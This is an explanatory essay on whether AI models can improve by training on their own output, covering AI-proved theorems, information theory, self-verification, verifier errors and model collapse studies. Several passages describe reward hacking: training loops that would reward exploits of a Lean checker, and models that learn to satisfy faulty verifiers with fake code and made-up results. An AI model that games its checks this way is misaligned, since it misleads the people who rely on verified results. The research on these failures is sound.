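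Most of the proofs AlphaProof learned from were its own. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, it solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, but AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants have nine hours in total. The result put the system among very strong students, not beyond all human mathematicians, and people had already solved every problem in the competition.

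### The proofs of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to settle open problems. On October 6, OpenAI released several hundred results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) counted 372, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Some of the results came with Lean certificates, but almost nobody had understood the proofs at the time.

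A month later, an AI-assisted proof settled the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials whose values stay between 0 and 1. The conjecture says that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies, at least one of its variables must noticeably influence it. It follows that a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The theorem limits the number of reads but not the total computing time (Swayne, 2026, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*).

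The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with its own research system, which ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. The proof builds on ideas from several human mathematicians, and Stanford researchers had settled a special case in August. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that other experts have gone through the argument and understood it. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof themselves given some more years. PSI does not name the model, and Aaronson does not know how much of the work to credit to the model and how much to the software PSI built around it.

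On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

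Such care was necessary because Lean's own software isn't flawless. Earlier in the year, researchers had used AI to help find a series of bugs in its checkers, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. But a training loop that rewards whatever the checker accepts would also reward a successful exploit, so a verifier good enough for human mathematicians may need strengthening before a model trains against it millions of times.

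*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's statement about his collaboration with Claude. Alpöge led Claude to a promising simpler setting, and Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. The timeline starts on October 6 with one of OpenAI's results and ends on November 16. According to Anthropic, Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis earlier in the year, though the attempt led by accident to a different new result. The statement doesn't explain how Anthropic trained the model.

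Days later, on November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem. The two results differ in strength, but both show that computing the permanent of a matrix takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows roughly as n to the power 2.25. Researchers had been trying to find this exponent since the late 1960s. Aaronson had not expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP (2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

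Nobody had proved these theorems before, so a model that began with human text can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. Their novelty doesn't show which training data made the proofs possible. Pretraining gave the models a vast mathematical literature, and one number theorist quoted in Quanta Magazine thought the Riemann argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Reinforcement learning on checked problems may have taught the models to use that literature. Long runs with many attempts also matter, and so can expert guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's observation that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Guidance was therefore not always essential, but the use of a single prompt doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model.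 To separate the causes, a developer would have to give the same problems and computing time to versions of one model with and without the self-training, and no developer has published such a comparison for these proofs.

However the proofs were produced, they could become training data. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the Riemann proof alone probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written. A checker has verified every step of the proof, and very little of it resembles anything humans have produced.

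## What theory says a self-training loop can and cannot gain

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof learned mostly from data they generated, but the rules of Go or the Lean checker scored every result. A well-known objection to loops without such a check is that processing data cannot add information to it. The objection rests on a sound theorem, but people disagree about how much of learning the theorem covers.

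### The data processing inequality

The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. An accurate report of a fair coin toss has one bit of mutual information with the toss, and a report written without looking at the coin has none. The data processing inequality is the theorem that copying, editing or otherwise processing the report can't raise this number without another look at the coin.

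Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the theorem to self-training. Let X be whatever the model is supposed to learn, θₜ its weights in round t, and Dₜ the data it generates in that round. Assume that generation and training use no information about X beyond what θₜ contains, and that any randomness in them is unrelated to X. Then:

1. I(Dₜ; X) ≤ I(θₜ; X), because the data comes from the weights and random noise.
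2. I(θₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(θₜ, Dₜ; X), because the new weights come from the old weights, the data and random noise.
3. I(θₜ, Dₜ; X) = I(θₜ; X), because the data contains nothing about X that the old weights lack.

It follows that I(θₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(θₜ; X). The model never has more information about X than it had at the start, no matter how it samples and trains or how many rounds it goes through.

An outside signal, such as fresh human data or a comparison with known answers, breaks the assumption. A pass-or-fail verdict can supply at most one bit. Singh and colleagues ran a loop on 7,500 mathematics problems with 32 solutions each, so the verdicts could add at most 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, per round. That is tiny compared with the text of the solutions, but the verdicts are the only part of the round's new data that the model could not have produced alone.

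The inequality sets an upper limit but doesn't predict whether a loop will improve or decline below that limit. In one loop run by Wang and colleagues, accuracy peaked in the fourth round and then fell. The inequality can't explain that decline, because the loop checked its answers against the known ones.

### Structure that comes from computing

AlphaZero seems to contradict the objection. The rules of chess and the training algorithm fit in a short program, yet running that program produced a network with megabytes of weights and superhuman skill. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that Shannon's information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, a conclusion they consider absurd.

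Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The best move in a chess position follows from the rules, so such an observer already knows it and has no uncertainty for a network to reduce. The mutual information between the network and the best move is therefore zero both before and after training, and the inequality holds however well or badly the network plays.

Finzi and colleagues instead consider an observer with a fixed computing budget T. Suppose that someone wants to send a dataset D in the shortest possible message. The message contains a program that predicts the data, plus whatever bits the receiver needs to fill in what the program leaves uncertain. Among all programs that run within the budget, let P\* be the one that minimises

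|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to fill in the rest. The length of P\* is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the number of remaining bits is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity is the structure that a learner with this budget can extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to it.

A string of alternating zeros and ones has very little entropy or epiplexity, while a string of coin flips has a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. By Shannon's measure, the long string contains only as much information as the seed. But no fast program can tell the output of a secure generator from true randomness, so its time-bounded entropy is close to its full length. A deterministic program has therefore created entropy for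 an observer with limited computing power, although there is nothing in the string for that observer to learn.

To see when computing also produces learnable structure, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. These are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps:

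- Under rule 15, which makes periodic patterns, the models soon learned all there was to learn.
- Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the results looked random.
- Under rule 54, they kept improving with more training, and the measured epiplexity was high.

The three rules are almost equally simple and take the same amount of computing to run. A developer can therefore use a lot of computing to generate data that teaches a model nothing.

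This is a reasonable account of what AlphaZero's weights contain. A player with unlimited computing power would need only the rules, since it could search every possible game to the end. AlphaZero's network can't do that, so it has to store shortcuts, such as which openings work and what a piece is worth in a particular position. Self-play derived those shortcuts from the rules, using thousands of processor-hours.

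In a further experiment with rule 54, models with moderate compute budgets learned increasingly elaborate shortcuts as those budgets grew. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, probably by running the rule itself, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. The shortcuts were worth learning only when the model had too little compute for the exact calculation.

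Reordering existing data can have a similar effect. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess records that put either the moves or the final position first. With the position first, a model had to work out how the game could have reached it, and the measured epiplexity was higher. After fine-tuning, the position-first models solved chess puzzles about as well as the moves-first models and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

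Epiplexity counts structure whether or not it is useful. Data from an invented game that nobody plays could score as highly as data from chess, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task. Their theory refutes the claim that data a model generates itself must be worthless, but it gives no reason to expect that a network trained on chess will improve at anything else.

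### Consequences and contingent facts

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) doubt that a language model can keep improving by imitating itself. They don't base this doubt on the data processing inequality, which they consider true but largely unhelpful for choosing between methods.

They give a simple example of a learner that gains information by computing. A list has n entries, all zeros except for a single 1 in a random position. The list determines the position completely, but a learner with time to inspect only b entries gains, on average,

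log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

bits about it. With 1,024 entries, inspecting half of them yields 5.5 bits, and inspecting them all yields the full 10. The list never changes and nothing new enters from outside. The learner simply gets at more of what was there.

Zenil and colleagues distinguish this kind of progress from acquiring new evidence. The factors of a large number follow from the number itself, and the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 follow from axioms mathematicians already had. With enough computing time, a model could in principle reach such results from what it knows. Contingent facts are ones that could have been otherwise, such as the result of yesterday's election or whether a new drug is safe. If two states of the world both fit everything in a model's data, computing on that data can't show which one is real. The model might work out which experiment would tell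 them apart, but the result has to come from outside the model.

In practice, it is hard to draw the line between what can be calculated and what must be measured. The melting point of a new alloy follows in principle from known physics, but the exact calculation may take so much computation that melting a sample is the only sensible way to find out. Many questions in chemistry and engineering are like this, and more computing power could allow some of them to be answered by calculation instead of experiment.

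Zenil and colleagues don't count self-play as a closed loop, because the rules and the winning condition stay fixed outside the network. Finzi and colleagues describe the same process as running a small program in a closed environment. These descriptions are compatible because the rules add little information and the rest comes from computation, but that computation reliably leads to true conclusions about chess only if the rules are fixed. A language model that reasons in ordinary prose has no such guarantee. Even if its weights contain every axiom it needs, it may make a mistake partway through an argument and then train on that mistake.

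### When a model can check its own work

A loop with no filter at all has no tendency to improve. Let Q be a model's current distribution of outputs and R the distribution of a successor that trains on unlimited samples from Q. Zenil and colleagues write the successor's expected training loss as

H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R)

When a successor model R is trained on the outputs of the current model Q, its expected cross-entropy loss is H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R). The successor can't change H(Q), the entropy of the current outputs. KL(Q ‖ R) measures how far the successor departs from the current model and is zero only when the two are identical, so perfect training returns an exact copy. Training on a limited sample introduces chance errors and tends to lose rare content, which is one route to model collapse. To improve, the loop needs some way to favour good outputs over bad ones.

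A model can provide this itself if it is better at judging answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the size of this advantage the *generation-verification gap*:

gap = score after filtering − score before filtering

A model can filter its own answers or those of another model. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and 55% of the answers it approves are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. The *relative gap* is this gap divided by the 60 points of possible improvement, or 25%. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and then average the results.

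The experiments tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question and one judgement per answer. On the GSM8K and MATH mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing under nearly every method of checking, even though they got some answers right. When models reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily, roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap did not rise steadily, partly because stronger models have less room to improve.

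Song and colleagues also had models judge one another. The gap widened with stronger judges and narrowed with stronger writers, because stronger writers' mistakes are harder to detect. Successful self-training therefore makes the next round of checking harder, unless the model also becomes a better judge.

The type of task matters as much as the model. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen-2 on trivia questions and on 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, with gaps in percentage points:

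| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

No model could usefully filter its own trivia answers. Checking a finished sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but only the largest models could check grids well enough to benefit. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' pretraining data included plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudoku grids.

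When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for every size. In the smaller models, some of the first-round improvement came from learning the required answer format. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, perhaps because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and filtered them out.

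These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a frontier model could gain today. The early stall is more informative, because a tenfold increase in size did not delay it. A better check might delay the stall. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model kept only answers that passed three different kinds of self-check, its gap on GSM8K was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 with the best single check.

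### Recognising a fact and recalling it

The gap is missing on trivia partly because a model can check a calculation by going through the steps, but to check a name or a date it has to remember the same fact it needed to answer the question. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) find in *The Future of Facts* that this explanation is incomplete, because models can recognise a fact before they can recall it.

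The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They fine-tuned eight open models on the sentences and regularly tested both recall and recognition. A recall question asked for the name of the cure. A recognition question gave a name, sometimes a false one, and asked whether it was the right cure. All eight models learned to recognise the facts first, and in most of them recall caught up with further training. The fine-tuning loss did not show when the gap between recognition and recall opened or closed.

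After the models trained on unrelated facts, their recall collapsed, while their recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. This suggests that a self-training loop could recover some half-forgotten facts, as long as the model still sometimes produces the right answer.

When Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Such a model would be a poor filter for its own training data because it would let outdated answers through.

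Larger models show a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little written about them, the models could neither recall nor recognise the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with more still they could also recall it. They could not recall the winning lottery numbers from any year.

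These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues, who asked whether models could pick out the right answers from their own attempts. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidate answers, as a user would, so a model could recognise an answer it would never have given. Self-checking may help a model retrieve facts it has partly learned, but it can't supply an arbitrary fact, such as a lottery number, that was never in the data.

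### Sharpening and coverage

If self-checking adds no information, its gains must come from something other than new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that models contain knowledge that takes a lot of computation to extract. A language model can quickly compute the probability of any complete answer, but finding its most probable answer may require searching an enormous number of possibilities.

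Suppose a model begins its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A program that picks the most likely token at each step will start with A and miss the most likely answer.

Sharpening moves probability towards the answers that the model rates most highly. In the version that Huang and colleagues analyse in detail, the rating is log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the base model's probability of giving answer y to question x. The model writes N answers to each question, keeps the most probable, and trains on it. Afterwards it can produce in one attempt what used to take N. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because the information was already in the base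 model.

The search has to find the answer first, and this depends on the base model's *coverage*. If y\* is the most probable answer to question x, the coverage coefficient is

C = E[1 / π(y\* | x)]

with the average taken over questions. If y\* turns up once in 100 attempts on every question, C is 100. If it turns up once in 10 attempts on half of the questions and once in a million on the rest, C is about 500,000. For long answers, C can be astronomically large in the worst case.

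Huang and colleagues prove that, for methods that can only sample answers from the base model and read their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to C. Filtering and fine-tuning comes close to this minimum, and a cleverer way of using the same samples can't remove the dependence on coverage. Reinforcement learning can sometimes do better if it deliberately explores unusual answers, because trying one answer may teach the model about others it hasn't tried. This works only if the set of models that training can reach has the right structure, and the proof doesn't show that this holds for real language models.

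The theory is about reaching the model's most probable answer, which may not be correct. Huang and colleagues found that it often is. Across six tasks and seven models, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers was often more accurate than picking the most probable token at each step. But if a model has learned a popular misconception, sharpening will make the model repeat it more consistently.

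The process also has a limit, because the base model's ratings are fixed. Once the model always gives the top-rated answer, further rounds can't improve it, and a hundred attempts at a problem are no more likely to solve it than one. This fits the early stall and falling pass@k that Song and colleagues measured, although their models judged answers differently. AlphaGo Zero had no such fixed target, because its search grew stronger along with its network.

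### A verifier that makes mistakes

An outside verifier can correct errors that the model can't detect, but most verifiers also make errors. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose also that the retrained model exactly reproduces the mix of right and wrong answers it was trained on. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 27 of the 30 right ones and 21 of the 70 wrong ones. The model then trains on these 48 answers, and its accuracy rises to 27/48, or about 56%.

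What happens next depends on the pattern of the mistakes. If they are fresh in every round, the same calculation applies again with the new accuracy a:

new accuracy = 0.9a / (0.9a + 0.3(1 − a))

Each round triples the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy approaches 100%.

Suppose instead that the verifier has a blind spot and accepts the same 30% of wrong answers every time, while still rejecting a tenth of the right answers at random. The first round goes as before. After that, the only wrong answers left are ones the verifier always accepts. Each further round removes some right answers and no wrong ones, so accuracy falls. If the verifier accepted every right answer, accuracy would just stop rising after the first round.

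| Verifier's mistakes | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh every round | 30% | 56% | 79% | 92% |
| Same wrong answers always pass, 10% of right ones rejected | 30% | 56% | 54% | 51% |
| Same wrong answers always pass, no right ones rejected | 30% | 59% | 59% | 59% |

The verifiers in the first two rows have identical error rates on the original model's answers, so testing them once before training would not distinguish them.

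Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar result for fresh mistakes in reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem. They use an index J, which is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. If p is the model's share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out, and the verifier's mistakes only slow this down. When J is negative, wrong answers take over. In the example above, J is 0.6 at first, but with the blind spot it falls to −0.1 after one round. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, uses the same index for the strength of the training signal.

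Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and adding artificial errors to the verdicts. In the extreme case of the coverage problem, where the model never gives a right answer (p = 1), their equation gives a rate of change of zero, so even a perfect verifier can't start the learning. When several answers are right, the theory predicts that the one most common at the start will eventually crowd out the others, so even an accurate verifier can reduce variety.

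A verifier's blind spots can stop a model from improving. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. The same was true of rejecting right answers written in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format. But a verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every answer by about the fiftieth training step, and accuracy stopped improving.

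Egashira and colleagues also tried verifiers that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but their accuracy levelled off below that of normal training. When the word was "python", the models learned to write something that looked like code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse this way even when the verifier wrongly accepted very few answers at the start, because training makes the accepted errors more common.

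Verifiers used in practice may be less dangerous than these. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on models from three families that trained against real but overly lenient software tests. The share of wrongly accepted answers drifted down in one family and stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran for twice as long. A flat share is closer to the last row of the table than to collapse, but it also means some errors never went away.

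The information built into the verifier also limits what a loop can gain in the long run. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses statistical models in which filtering first improves results by removing random error, but repeated retraining then converges on what the verifier encodes. A biased verifier therefore pulls the model away from the truth. How far this applies to language models is an open question. If it does apply, a trained judge would limit what the model can learn, while a sound proof checker would let the model keep improving as long as it can find new proofs.

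## Experiments that retrain models on unchecked output

The loops in the previous section had some way to tell better outputs from worse ones, even if it was only the model's own judgement. The best-known warnings about self-training come from loops with no such check, where each new model trains on the previous model's output. In experiments, these loops usually make the model worse, as the theory predicts, but how much worse varies widely and depends mainly on whether the original data stays in the training set.

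### Model collapse in a small language model

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen to future GPT models if earlier ones wrote much of the text online. Their *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made "model collapse" a familiar term. They describe an early stage, in which a model loses rare content, and a late stage, in which its output has little resemblance to the original data and often much less variety.

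Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a Meta model with only 125 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For every block of 64 tokens, the model then wrote the next 64, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process up to a ninth generation.

The researchers measured the damage by perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When generations after the first trained on none of the original data, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. The model had scored 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later generations kept most of the first one's improvement. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation, perplexity rose only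 slightly.

The later models increasingly produced text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made this worse because it looks for high-probability continuations and so favours stock phrases. But when they penalised repetition, the later models did even worse.

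Rare content disappears first because a finite sample can miss it entirely. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions some subject, and each generation trains on 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data will then never mention the subject again. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this idealised case subjects vanish until only one is left, and that each subject's chance of being the last equals its original share of the data. A real language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost subject can still reappear.

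### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The same paper proves that collapse is inevitable for a Gaussian, or bell curve, that somebody keeps refitting to its own samples. Take 100 samples from a bell curve, estimate its mean and variance, draw 100 new samples from the estimated curve, and repeat. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = σ²ₜ × (χ²₉₉ / 99)

Here χ²₉₉ is the sum of the squares of 99 independent draws from a standard bell curve. Its average is 99, so the factor averages 1 and no single refit is biased towards a smaller variance. But the factor typically differs from 1 by about 14%, and a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 98% of the original. The average of ln(χ²₉₉/99) is about −0.0101, so the typical variance shrinks by about 1% per generation. After 100 generations it is e^(−1.01), or about 36% of the original, and after 500 it is below 1%.

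The average over many runs behaves quite differently. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, study the version with a known mean and show that the expected squared error of the variance after T generations is

((1 + 2/n)ᵀ − 1) σ⁴

for n samples per generation. With 100 samples and 100 generations, this is about 6.2σ⁴. If the variance had fallen to zero in every run, the error would be only σ⁴. The average is so large because of a few runs in which the variance happened to grow many times over. So the expected error grows without limit even though the chance that the variance has almost vanished approaches 100%.

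The typical variance shrinks by roughly 1/n each generation, where n is the number of samples per generation, so with 10,000 samples it would still be about 99% of the original after 100 generations. Sampling error is therefore a weak reason to fear a few rounds of training on billions of tokens. But neural networks also make errors because they can't represent every distribution exactly and their training is imperfect, and neither problem goes away with more samples.

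Sampling error can stay bounded over any number of generations if the dataset grows fast enough. When the variance is known and only the mean needs estimating, each generation adds an error of 1/nₜ, where nₜ is its number of samples. If the dataset starts with n samples and doubles every generation, these errors add up to 2/n, twice the error of the first fit. Xu and colleagues show that the dataset has to grow faster than linearly with the number of generations, and faster still if the estimates are biased. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves for bell curves and linear regression that collapse happens with probability one unless the dataset grows fast enough or the old data is kept.

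### Replacing old data or keeping it

Keeping the old data is the easier remedy. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of repeatedly training models on model output. One replaced the previous dataset with each model's output, and the other added that output to all the earlier data, including the original data.

One experiment trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. Each round started with an untrained model. When new stories replaced the old ones, the test loss rose round after round, and by the eighth round the largest model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". When new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

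Accumulating data also makes the dataset bigger, which could have explained why it worked. To check, the researchers discarded the old data but generated enough new stories to match the size of the accumulated set. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Accumulation worked equally well for a model that generates molecular structures. For one that generates faces, the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

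Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, shows why keeping the data matters so much. The true weights are w\*. In each round t, the previous round's model, with weights wₜ₋₁, labels the same inputs, with random noise added to the labels. Fitting only the new batch would give weights wₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where eₜ is the error due to the new noise.

If the new batch replaces the old data, that fit is the new model:

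wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + eₜ

If the data accumulates, the new batch is only one of t equal batches, and the new model is the average of their fits:

wₜ = ((t − 1)/t) wₜ₋₁ + (1/t)(wₜ₋₁ + eₜ) = wₜ₋₁ + eₜ/t

The noise in round t now moves the model only 1/t as far. Independent errors add up as squares, so its contribution to the expected squared error shrinks by a factor of t². Let V be the expected squared error of the first model, which is σ²d/(T − d − 1) for d inputs, T examples per batch and noise of variance σ². After t rounds the errors are:

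- replacing: V × t
- accumulating: V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. After 100 rounds, replacing gives an error of 100V and accumulating gives 1.63V. The error in the experiment with larger synthetic datasets falls between the two. It equals V × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t), which is only 2.9V after ten rounds but grows without limit.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the π²/6 result beyond linear regression to a broad family of statistical models. The result is reassuring because the error stays bounded even as the share of original data in the accumulated set falls to 1/t. But the error also never drops below V, so in this theoretical model, accumulating data makes self-training fairly harmless but not beneficial.

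### Small shares of synthetic data

Developers who add synthetic data usually want a bigger dataset to produce a better model. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied whether it still does when a constant share of the data is synthetic. For linear regression with many more examples than inputs, they find

test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic labels are from the truth. More data shrinks the first term but has no effect on the second. The error therefore levels off unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

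The researchers stress that even 1% synthetic data can cause this, though the formula shows that the effect may be small. With 100 inputs and both σ² and c² equal to 1, a 1% share puts the floor at 0.0001, and the first term doesn't fall that low until the dataset has a million examples. With a 10% share, the floor is 0.01, and the first term falls to that level at 10,000 examples.

This "collapse" happens in a single round of training and means that progress stops, whereas the models in the earlier experiments got worse. It also assumes that c² stays the same however large the dataset becomes. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because in the regression they analysed, bigger batches produce a more accurate model, which then produces more accurate labels, so the mismatch shrinks.

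Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and a model's imitations of them. Even a moderate share of imitations slowed the improvement from extra data, and the researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually. In a separate experiment that trained models only on imitations, deeper models did better than shallow ones on smaller datasets but worse on the largest.

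### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much of the alarm about model collapse comes from using one name for several different failures. They found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In some papers it covers any increase in error, and in others only error that grows without limit. Other definitions include vanishing variance, the loss of rare content, smaller gains from extra data, and output that the real data would never contain.

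Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the 2023 preprint of the *Nature* paper. Perplexity in its language experiment rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5% and 50% above that of the first model, so the models did not keep getting worse. The proof about bell curves also combines two separate effects. The mean drifts, which makes the average distance from the original curve grow without limit, and the curve loses variance.

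Their main objection is that the worst results assume developers delete all earlier data in every round and train only on the latest model's output. Real pretraining sets have grown from one generation of models to the next. Schaeffer is also a lead author of the paper on accumulating data, so this isn't a neutral verdict, but the description of the experiments is accurate. They accept that losing rare content is a real threat that could particularly harm minority groups.

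Collapse is irreversible when a model trains only on its own output, because it can't recover content that no longer appears in its data. Xie and Hu write in their review that collapse is "generally considered irreversible", but a developer who has kept the original data can train on it again.

### The OLMo-2 study

Most of these experiments used tiny models or none at all, so they did not show whether a capable model would do better. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* with OLMo-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. OLMo-2's pretraining data is public, so the researchers could measure the models' perplexity on their original training text.

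In each round, a model generated one billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. The researchers ran three rounds with three kinds of prompt: an empty one, or the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage sampled from the pretraining data. After every round they tested the model on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning and reading.

| Model and prompt | Benchmark average, before → after three rounds | Perplexity, before → after three rounds |
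|---|---|---|
| 7B, empty | 59.9 → 58.6 | 11.04 → 11.84 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 → 58.4 | 11.04 → 11.99 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 → 59.0 | 11.04 → 12.01 |
| 13B, empty | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.24 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 → 63.1 | 9.61 → 10.07 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.12 |

Both measures were worse after three rounds in all six cases, and the larger model was no better protected. With empty prompts, the 13B model's perplexity did improve to 9.32 in the first round before getting worse, but its benchmark average fell straight away. The changes are small, and nothing here resembles the gibberish of the early experiments. Since the researchers also give no margins of error, the consistent direction is more convincing than any single figure.

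The losses showed no clear pattern across tests. With empty prompts, the 7B model lost the most on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, where its score fell from 29.0 to 26.0. It lost only 0.4 points on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. This would fit an early loss of rare content, but the 13B model lost the most on a reading test.

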